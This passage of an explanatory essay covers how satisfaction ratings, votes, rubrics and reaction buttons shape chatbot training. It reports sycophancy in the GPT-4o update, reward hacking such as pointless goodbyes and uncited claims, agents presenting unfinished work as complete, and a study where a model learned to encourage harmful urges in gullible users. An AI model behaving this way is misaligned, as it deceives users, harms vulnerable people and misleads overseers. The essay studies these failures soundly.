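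Simulated callers may not behave like people, but Ultes and colleagues had already found much the same with paid testers who telephoned the Cambridge restaurant system. The researchers trained the system using one of three rewards, which were task success, estimated quality and the testers' own answers to "How satisfied are you with the interaction?" Success rates were similar for all three. The testers' answers are the closest to a customer satisfaction score, so this is good evidence that training on satisfaction needn't reduce success. However, the experiment was small, with two training runs for each reward and one easy task.

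The satisfaction reward could also improve the conversation. In one successful call, the system trained on success greeted the caller twice and asked about price three times before naming a restaurant. The model that estimated quality scored this call 1. Ultes and colleagues found that training on estimated quality reduced such repetition.

### Why success held up

These results are evidence that rewarding satisfaction doesn't always make a system worse at its task. The experiments don't show why, so the reasons below are interpretation.

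One likely reason is that the quality estimate relied on signs of the same problems that cause failure. A restaurant search usually fails because the system has misheard or missed a requirement. These misunderstandings also make the system repeat questions, which lowers the quality score. Dialogues that went smoothly but still failed were therefore probably rare.

These systems also couldn't flatter callers, because they could only choose from a few kinds of move, such as asking for a price range or confirming a location. Praise wouldn't have raised the quality estimate anyway, since it didn't depend on the wording of replies. A modern language model has far more freedom in what it says, and can learn to persuade raters that a wrong answer is right.

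The testers' own ratings may also have worked because mistakes were easy to notice. A caller who asks for a cheap Italian restaurant and hears about an expensive French one knows at once that something is wrong. The testers could probably judge whether the system had succeeded more accurately than someone who asks for legal advice can.

If the quality estimate worked because smooth conversations usually succeeded, it should work less well where smoothness is a weaker sign of success. Some evidence for this comes from simulations by Ultes and colleagues, in which the satisfaction reward lowered success at finding Cambridge hotels from 79% to 66% when the error rate was 15%. They suggest that such losses grow with noise and with how much the new task differs from the bus enquiries they trained the model on.

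Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, made the simulated callers less cooperative, mainly by having them volunteer less information. Success and satisfaction then conflicted, which they had not done in the easier tests. With 15% errors, the success reward produced 90% success and an estimated quality of 1.96, while the satisfaction reward produced 78% success and an estimated quality of 2.58.

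The system trained on satisfaction also confirmed details more often, in situations where the one trained on success asked for new ones. Confirming a detail can prevent a mistake and reassure callers that they were heard, but it doesn't get information they haven't given. This may be why the system trained on satisfaction did worse with callers who volunteered little.

In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) based the satisfaction reward on a quality estimate made from the words of the conversation instead of speech-recognition data. On a harder version of the Let's Go bus task, this reward produced 97% success, compared with 81% for the success reward. But a restaurant system trained on the same quality estimate reached only 44% success, compared with 99% with the success reward.

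A possible explanation for the good result on the bus task is that a quality estimate can give partial credit, which may help a system learn a difficult task from only 1,000 practice conversations. The success reward directly measures what the researcher wanted, but it gives every failed call of the same length the same score, however close the system came. The restaurant result shows the drawback of relying on a quality estimate trained only on bus enquiries.

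### Combining the rewards

Ultes and Maier also tried mixtures of the two rewards, and recommended a weight of 0.6 on success and 0.4 on quality. With these weights, the clumsy success in the earlier example earns −10 + 12 + 2 = 4 points and the smooth failure earns −6 + 8 = 2. The success now ranks first by only 2 points, so they also tested a version that gives points for quality only if the task succeeds, which lowers the smooth failure's score to −6.

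At the recommended weights, both versions achieved 88% success, and estimated quality was 2.34 without the condition and 2.54 with it. With all the weight on quality, success was only 80% even with the condition. This may be because the formula then gives the clumsy success −5 and the smooth failure −6, so the system gains very little by completing a difficult call. Differences of a few points in these tests may be due to chance, since the two formulas are identical when all the weight is on success, yet their success rates were 90% and 87%.

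In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a combined reward on a system that can choose its own words. Their system, LUSTER, uses a language model to search a database and make bookings, and it also chooses an emotional tone for each reply, such as compassionate or enthusiastic.

To calculate the sentiment reward, LUSTER generates several possible replies and a simulated user reacts to each. A reply gets a higher reward if it produces a more positive emotion than the alternatives. The success reward depends on whether the whole conversation achieves the user's goal. Feng and colleagues tried each reward separately and then together, using two language models, Llama and Phi. Sentiment in the table runs from −1 to 1.

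| Training | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Then sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Then success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With Llama, rewarding sentiment alone made simulated users happier but reduced success by almost six percentage points. It also raised the rate of missing or invented details in replies from 1.50% to 2.19%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply could please the simulated user even when its information was false or incomplete. But with Phi, the same reward slightly increased success. Freedom to choose words may make it possible for sentiment and success to conflict, but they don't always. The combined reward gave the highest success with both models, though only slightly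 higher than rewarding success alone.

Developers of newer agents also combine rewards. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes a reward for completing the task correctly and others for how the agent treats the user. The latter include a 0.05 bonus for fully following the user's stated preferences and penalties for violating them.

Feng and colleagues also had paid testers use LUSTER and a version without the emotional components. Testers reported success in 90.9% of conversations with LUSTER and 87.8% with the simpler version. With about 100 ratings for each, this difference could easily be chance, and it again measures only what testers believed. LUSTER asked for clarification in 72.7% of conversations, against 53.1% for the simpler version, and ended warmly in 22.2%, against 10.2%. Clarifying questions can help a system complete the task, while a warm goodbye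 comes too late to affect it. Both may have raised the testers' ratings, but their effects can't be separated.

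## What annotators and voters are asked: comparison forms and rubrics

Each telephone system had a narrow task, so researchers could check whether a caller got the right train or restaurant. People ask a language model for anything from a poem to a tax calculation, and no single check of success covers them all. Developers therefore rely heavily on human judgment, and what they learn depends on the questions they ask annotators and voters.

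### InstructGPT's form

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings. To evaluate the models, contractors also scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it. Four covered whether the answer failed to follow the instruction, met any stated constraint, made things up or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The other seven covered sexual content, violent content, encouragement of violence or self-harm, insults to protected groups, harmful advice, opinions and moral judgments.

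Contractors could fill in nearly all of this form just by reading, and none of it covered what happened when somebody used the answer. The researchers had tried one question of that kind, on whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped it because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The contractors also had to guess what users wanted, since most requests came from OpenAI's customers.

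When contractors labelled training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. Ouyang and colleagues say these two were what they really cared about. Using the same order in training would have required them to decide when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

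InstructGPT was nevertheless more truthful than GPT-3, the model it was built from. On tasks where an answer should use only information in the request, such as summarising a passage, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. This is probably because an invented detail usually makes an answer less helpful too, at least when the contractor rating it notices. Contractors can check a summary against the original passage.

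### Do separate boxes bring separate information?

An overall score doesn't show why a rater liked an answer. To find out, the chip company NVIDIA had annotators score several qualities separately, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe in *HelpSteer*. About 200 people scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on each of the following:

- *Helpfulness* is the overall score.
- *Correctness* means including all pertinent facts without errors.
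- *Coherence* means consistent and clear expression.
- *Complexity* is the intellectual depth of the answer, from basic language to expert knowledge.
- *Verbosity* is the amount of detail.

Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. The four together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7% (the square of its exact correlation, 0.8525), so adding the other three scores barely improved the prediction.

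For a second collection, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people score each answer and discarded about half the annotations, many of them from people who often disagreed with others. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose to 0.943, while that between helpfulness and verbosity fell to 0.06, even though the average answer was three times as long.

These figures ease the worry that raters reward length, and they suggest that raters care a great deal about whether an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues think correctness mattered more in the newer data because nearly all the answers were coherent, so there were fewer other differences between good and bad answers.

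However, the correctness score is itself an impression, and its definition overlaps with that of helpfulness, because an answer that leaves out relevant facts is both less correct and less helpful. The halo effect may also have raised the correlation. Annotators' agreement with one another was about 0.79 for each score, where 1 is perfect. If their errors on the two scores were unrelated, even averages of three people's scores could correlate at only about 0.92. The observed correlation was slightly higher, at 0.943, which suggests that annotators who overrated an answer's helpfulness tended to overrate its correctness too. The calculation is rough, though, and the difference is small.

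The extra boxes are still useful for training. Predicting verbosity separately makes a reward model less likely to treat length as quality, and trainers can decide how much each score should count. The reward model trained on the newer data was also much more accurate at picking the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test. On the reasoning questions it was right 90.7% of the time, while a model trained on the older data was right 54.9% of the time, little better than guessing. The newer collection had different requests, stronger answers and more careful annotation, so we can't attribute the gain to any one of these differences. But the result shows that a reward model trained on people's impressions can track correctness well.

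The annotators had no programming expertise, so the researchers filtered out requests containing code. This was sensible, because the annotators couldn't have judged whether the code was correct. But it also removed many of the tasks for which a developer could have run the answer and compared the scores with the result.

### Mistakes in a confident style

A better test of a correctness box is to change an answer's manner and see whether raters still find its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They first had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, including product descriptions, summaries and how-to guides. Another group gave each text an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and details that contradicted the request lowered it much less.

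The researchers also paired some answers with the wrong question. An answer about making gin is just as accurate under a question about bicycles, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers, apparently because their poor opinion of the whole answer affected how they judged its accuracy.

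For the main experiment, the researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write in either a cautious, uncertain style or an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers, who were told to use Google or Wikipedia, marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
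|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught at most 57% of the faulty answers in the cautious style and 9% in the assertive style. Confidence hid failures from these raters, much as warmth hid them from users in the invented example, even though the raters were asked directly about accuracy and allowed to look things up.

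The sample had only about 60 answers in each style, so the assertive answers may have contained more errors than the ordinary ones only by chance. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The table also leaves out refusals, which were much more common in the cautious style. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their own judgments weren't unbiased. But none of this is likely to explain why the crowdworkers marked so few errors in assertive answers.

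Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), so a model trained on such scores could learn to sound more certain. Hosking and colleagues found some sign of this in Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF and was more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

### Public votes and style control

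Paid annotators judge answers to other people's questions, while users of the public website Chatbot Arena write their own. Two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. *Chatbot Arena*, a presentation by its founders (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues), reports more than 1.5 million votes and calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

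Voters know what they wanted, which is an advantage over contractors. But they may have asked precisely because they don't know the answer, and a vote doesn't record whether they checked. The site's operators also suspected that models were winning votes by writing longer answers with more formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they adjusted the ranking. The adjustment, called style control, uses the formula for reward models from the first section with added terms for style:

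P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The z terms are differences between their answers in length, lists, headings and bold text, and each γ is the effect of one of these differences on the vote. The length difference is A's length minus B's, divided by the sum of the two, so 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short than when they are long. The operators then normalised the differences to make their effects comparable. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the strengths and style effects together.

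The estimated effects were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. The following examples combine these figures with invented model strengths. "More formatting" means one more unit of lists, headings and bold text.

| Strength of A minus strength of B | A's style compared with B's | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same | 50% |
| 0 | One unit longer | 56% |
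| 0 | One unit longer, with more formatting | 58% |
| −0.2 | Same | 45% |
| −0.2 | One unit longer, with more formatting | 53% |

In the last row, A wins more often than it loses even though B is the stronger model. Such effects were large enough to change the real ranking. After the adjustment, the top model stayed the same, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

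Style control can remove some credit that a model deserved, because a worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. LMSYS warns that the method doesn't account for this. Style control also doesn't adjust for any quality that nobody measured, including confidence. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains that the operators later added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. An adjusted score still records which answers people preferred, with some reasons for the preference taken out. The adjustment changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still rewards length.

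The same method can correct for other voter habits. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company added a term in May 2026 because voters in some conversations favoured the answer on the left.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to train for votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on LMArena that differed from the one it had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, LMArena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. It added that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers".

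Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its LMArena rank would have downloaded a different model from the one LMArena had ranked. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves. It also tightened its rules and promised to rank the downloadable version.

The statement shows that Meta had customised the entry to suit voters, but not whether the customised model was worse at people's tasks or how much of its score came from style. To find out, someone would have to give both versions the same problems and check the results.

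A developer can also gain an advantage by entering many models, because the best of several uncertain scores tends to be too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies with more public models on the site tended to have higher top scores. This is weak evidence on its own, since companies that release many models may be better at making them. In September 2025 the site began marking the score of any model that had competed anonymously before its release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't correct for a model having learned what voters like.

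### Votes for citations

Citations let a voter who isn't an expert check an answer by opening the cited web page and seeing whether it supports the claim. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied whether votes reflect this kind of checking. They collected 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models that search the web, then added features of the answers to the same kind of formula that style control uses.

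Longer answers won more votes (an effect of 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209). For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to split the answers into separate claims and label each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had an effect of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Between two otherwise equal answers, one more unit of either kind would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

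Voters apparently gave irrelevant citations about as much credit as useful ones. The simplest explanation is that most of them didn't open the links and took several sources as a sign of careful work. Listeners in the airline experiment similarly gave credit for visible effort. But Miroyan and colleagues emphasise that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked, and the language model may have misjudged some of the pages.

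The votes weren't arbitrary. Three experts judged 100 of the same pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Voters also cared less about length when they wanted a simple fact. But irrelevant citations are easier to produce than relevant ones, and a model trained on these votes could get the same reward for either. Citations would then no longer indicate careful work.

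Arena has since begun checking claims itself. By mid-July 2026 it had introduced a ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of the answers. For this ranking, it labelled over 2 million claims from real conversations, counting a claim as accurate if credible online sources confirm it. Accuracy has a default weight of 25%, which Arena considers enough to keep an inaccurate model from the top. Users have to switch this ranking on, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains, and the standard ranking still relies on voters to judge accuracy.

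Arena no longer relies on users choosing between two answers to rank agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line. Its agent ranking, launched in June 2026, combines users' approval, their praise and complaints, how well the agent responds to corrections, and a record of failed commands. Only the last of these does not depend on the user's opinion. Arena reports that agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who believes the work is finished may well approve it. In October 2026 the company added a separate index of such failures.

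### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also replace a general question with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for a particular request. A grader, often another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward comes from these weighted criteria. If each criterion cⱼ counts as 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, and wⱼ is its weight, a simple version is

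reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

A rubric whose only criterion is, for example, "the answer matches the known solution" or "the program passes its tests" gives an ordinary outcome-based reward. Rubrics can therefore reward manner, outcome or both, depending on their criteria and on what the grader can check.

Developers mostly want rubrics for tasks that can't be checked automatically. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that a reward based on automatic checks needs a known right answer. A request for advice or a long explanation rarely has one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes QuRL, a system that uses material from the web to build a separate rubric for each open-ended question.

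Rubrics can also improve on a check of the final answer. A model may reach the right number in a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and a check of the number alone would give it full credit. The survey describes rubrics that subtract points for the faulty steps. It also reports that combining automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Similarly, a combined reward sometimes did better than a single one for telephone systems.

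### A rubric for one refund

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's AI assistant, "You charged my card twice for order 5512. Please refund the extra $40." The payment records confirm the double charge. A rubric for this request might have the criteria below.

| Criterion | Weight | Where the grader must look |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right order and amount | 1 | Conversation |
| Does not ask for details the customer has already given | 1 | Conversation |
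| Apologises for the mistake | 1 | Conversation |
| Gives a refund time that matches company policy | 1 | Conversation and written policy |
| Issues one refund of $40 to the right card | 4 | Payment system |
| The money arrives by the promised date | 2 | Payment records after that date |

Suppose a warm assistant apologises, says it has issued the refund and gives the correct waiting time, but never sends the refund. A curt assistant issues the refund, which arrives on time, and gives the same information without apologising. The grader, with access to the payment records, gives the warm assistant 4 points out of 10 and the curt one 9.

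A grader that sees only the conversation can't confirm whether either assistant met the last two criteria. If it believes both assistants, the warm one gets 10 points and the curt one gets 9. If it awards no points for those criteria, they get 4 and 3. If it excludes them from the total, they get 4 out of 4 and 3 out of 4. The warm assistant scores higher in all three cases, even though six of the ten points were for the refund.

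Changing the rubric's weights wouldn't help. If an assistant would write the same message whether or not it had issued the refund, a grader who sees only that message has to score both cases alike. Adding graders or using a more capable one wouldn't change this. If issuing the refund takes extra effort or risks an error, training may even favour skipping the refund.

A better rubric can still correct a good deal by adding a question the old form left out, keeping an apology from making up for a wrong amount, and giving the grader the policy or source passage to compare with the answer. It can also direct graders' attention. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, overall scores followed specific errors more closely when the people giving them had just checked the answer for those errors. This may be partly because they wanted their scores to match the errors they had marked, rather than because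 they judged the answer more carefully.

A rubric could also require proof, such as a refund number. This would help only if the grader can look the number up, since an assistant that invents a refund can also invent a number. A confirmation directly from the payment system is much better evidence than the assistant's description of it, provided the assistant can't edit or hide the record. With that confirmation, the grader could score the fifth criterion at once but would still have to wait until the promised date to score the sixth.

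## Reaction buttons in deployed chatbots

Chatbot companies collect feedback through buttons because few people would fill in a rubric after asking for a recipe. The clicks are free and come from people with real requests. Meta and OpenAI have described training on such clicks, Meta in a planned experiment and OpenAI after a release that went wrong.

### Meta's heart button

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained on these hearts. About 0.1% of replies receive one. Hearts are most common in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bond with the chatbot. Users often give them at the end of a conversation as a friendly goodbye.

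The researchers collected a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They labelled a reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and chose the examples so that 10% had one. A 0 is weak evidence of a reply's quality, because users give no heart to 999 replies in 1,000, including nearly all the good ones. Even so, the reward model they trained on these labels predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests.

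The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Users did give hearts to answers that seemed correct, but Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. Training gave all three a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, which came from annotators' choices between answers, and 0.3 on a safety reward. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million messages.

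| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million replies, so a 28% gain is about 280 more. Han and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger. They treat every reply as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is wider and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

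Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length changed by no more than 2%. In these conversations a warm reply may be much of what the user wanted, so a heart may reflect a real benefit, but its meaning is less clear when the answer is about tax.

### Goodbyes

The version that gave hearts the most weight began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

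In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a good conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. The reward model could learn that hearts and goodbyes go together, but not that saying goodbye early doesn't make a conversation go well. This is a simple case of Goodhart's point about past regularities.

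The goodbyes probably account for little of the gain in hearts. If the added goodbyes were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, presumably the brighter tone. A company that filtered out the odd goodbyes would remove the most visible fault but keep nearly all of the change in manner.

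### The fall in helpfulness

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the version with the highest heart weight. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between reward-model scores are meaningful. If the published averages are on the reward model's original scale, the larger drop of 0.25 implies, by the formula in the first section, that annotators would choose the baseline's answer over the highest-weight version's about 56% of the time. For the middle version, the figure is about 52%.

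This loss is modest, and it doesn't show that users solved fewer problems, because the helpfulness score, like the reward Meta compared it with, is based on people's impressions of answers. Experiments that change only the tone would be needed to test whether a warmer tone by itself makes answers less accurate.

The cause of the loss in helpfulness is also uncertain. Han and colleagues generally found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, so it is unlikely that pleasing replies are simply unhelpful. They attribute the loss to the fixed amount of training, which leaves less for helpfulness when some of it goes to hearts. Adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts to the two existing weights cuts helpfulness from 70% of the total to 54%. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the two tasks compete for effort even if neither harms the other directly. Giving the same weight to an unrelated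 goal would show how much of the loss comes from this competition alone.

Han and colleagues suggest that future work reward predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This condition would be weaker than Ultes and Maier's similar one, because it would depend on a prediction of what annotators like instead of on whether the task was completed. It would probably stop the pointless goodbyes, which annotators can easily spot, but not a friendly wrong answer that convinces them.

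### Hearts, return visits and results

Meta had good reasons for using the button. Paid annotators follow written guidelines and may not share the priorities of the people who use the chatbot. Hearts are plentiful across millions of conversations and are clearly positive. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later, even after Han and colleagues accounted for how many messages users had sent and how often they had generated images.

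A user's odds of returning were 8% higher for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with a heart, and 5% higher for a similar increase in thumbs-up. The odds were 7% lower for a similar increase in thumbs-down. If 30% of users normally return, 8% higher odds would mean about 31.6% return.

Hearts appear on only one reply in a thousand, so an increase of ten percentage points would be enormous. The 28% gain in the live test raised the share of replies with a heart by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, the correlation would predict that this gain increased the odds of returning by about 0.02%. The cheerful tone may also have affected many users who never touch the button, so its effect on return visits could be larger, or negative. The correlation can't show what that effect is, because people who already like the chatbot are likely both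 to give hearts and to come back.

*Retention*, the share of users who return, doesn't measure task success either. A user with a visa question may leave for good because the answer was correct, or return because it was wrong and the problem is still there. Call centres count a repeat contact as a sign that the agent didn't solve the problem, whereas chatbot companies tend to count it as a sign that the customer is happy. Either can be right, and a record of the visit alone isn't enough to tell which. With a coding tool, the company can at least see whether the user keeps the code.

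Retention can rise even when users have no task. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an app in which people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a reply. The app generated several replies and sent the one with the highest score, which made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. These are reasonable signs of success for an entertainment app, but they don't measure whether a problem was solved.

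The two companies' signals also encouraged opposite behaviour. Irvine and colleagues rewarded replies that kept people talking, whereas Meta's hearts rewarded replies that sounded like the end of a conversation. Both groups justified their signal by its connection with retention, but signals with that connection can evidently teach a chatbot very different behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI was already using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape ChatGPT's behaviour when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a further reward based on these ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to the use of memory.

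Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the version on the strength of the favourable results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

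The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

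Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that several of them may have contributed to the problem in combination. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and OpenAI thought this feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. To isolate the effect of the added reward from thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without it, and its account describes no such comparison.

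The account shows that OpenAI's live test was not an independent check on the training. Such tests use thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should get better thumbs ratings, and will probably be chosen more often, whether or not its answers are more useful. The testers who felt uneasy were judging the model in a different way, so their opinion deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

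Observing users for longer might not have helped if OpenAI had only looked at whether they came back. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a New York Times report that the April version won its live tests because users returned more often. If that report is right, retention favored the wrong version, as the ratings did.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it also promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the live tests looked good, and to include sycophancy tests in the approval process.

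In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it had changed how it used feedback, but did not explain how. It said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for than about time spent, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. The first aim concerns the outcome, while return visits are something the company can count and have all the difficulties described above.

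OpenAI made a more concrete change with GPT-5 that month. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety, says the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster of the new models. In early live tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

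This is a large improvement in something the thumbs ratings had failed to measure, though a less sycophantic answer isn't necessarily correct. OpenAI still learns from users' choices. GPT-5 has a component that selects either a fast or a slower model to answer, and OpenAI trains it partly on when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and measured correctness.

### Users who are easily influenced

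OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o update's bad behavior within days, partly because it affected many people at once. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what an assistant would learn if only a few users rewarded harmful answers, which would be harder to notice.

They trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. After each round of training, the new version held more conversations and received new ratings. The conversations covered four situations:

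- People in a therapy-like conversation describe a harmful urge, such as using drugs.
- People ask the assistant to book something, but the booking tool fails.
- People ask whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- People ask political questions that reveal their own views.

The original model behaved well in most of these conversations. When all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage drug use, leave out the dangers of a harmful choice and agree with extreme political opinions.

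For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made the ratings more realistic. Most users now rewarded sound advice, and as few as 2% approved when the assistant encouraged the harmful urge. Background information about this small group suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the researchers didn't tell it that those users were gullible.

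An invented example shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while for easily influenced users the figures are 30% and 90%. An assistant that gives everyone sound advice gets an average approval of

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0%.

If it encourages only the easily influenced users, it gets

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2%.

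Encouraging everyone would reduce approval to 11.6%, so ordinary users' ratings prevent the assistant from doing that. Those ratings have no effect on how it treats people it can tell apart from ordinary users. If there are fewer such people, the extra reward is smaller and the assistant learns the behaviour more slowly, but the same policy still scores highest. The company would see approval rise by about one percentage point and might well take this as good news.

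Paid annotators offer some protection against targeted persuasion, because the assistant usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn what persuades annotators on average, but not what persuades a particular lonely or dependent user. The information that lets a chatbot personalize its advice to a user also lets it tailor persuasion to that user.

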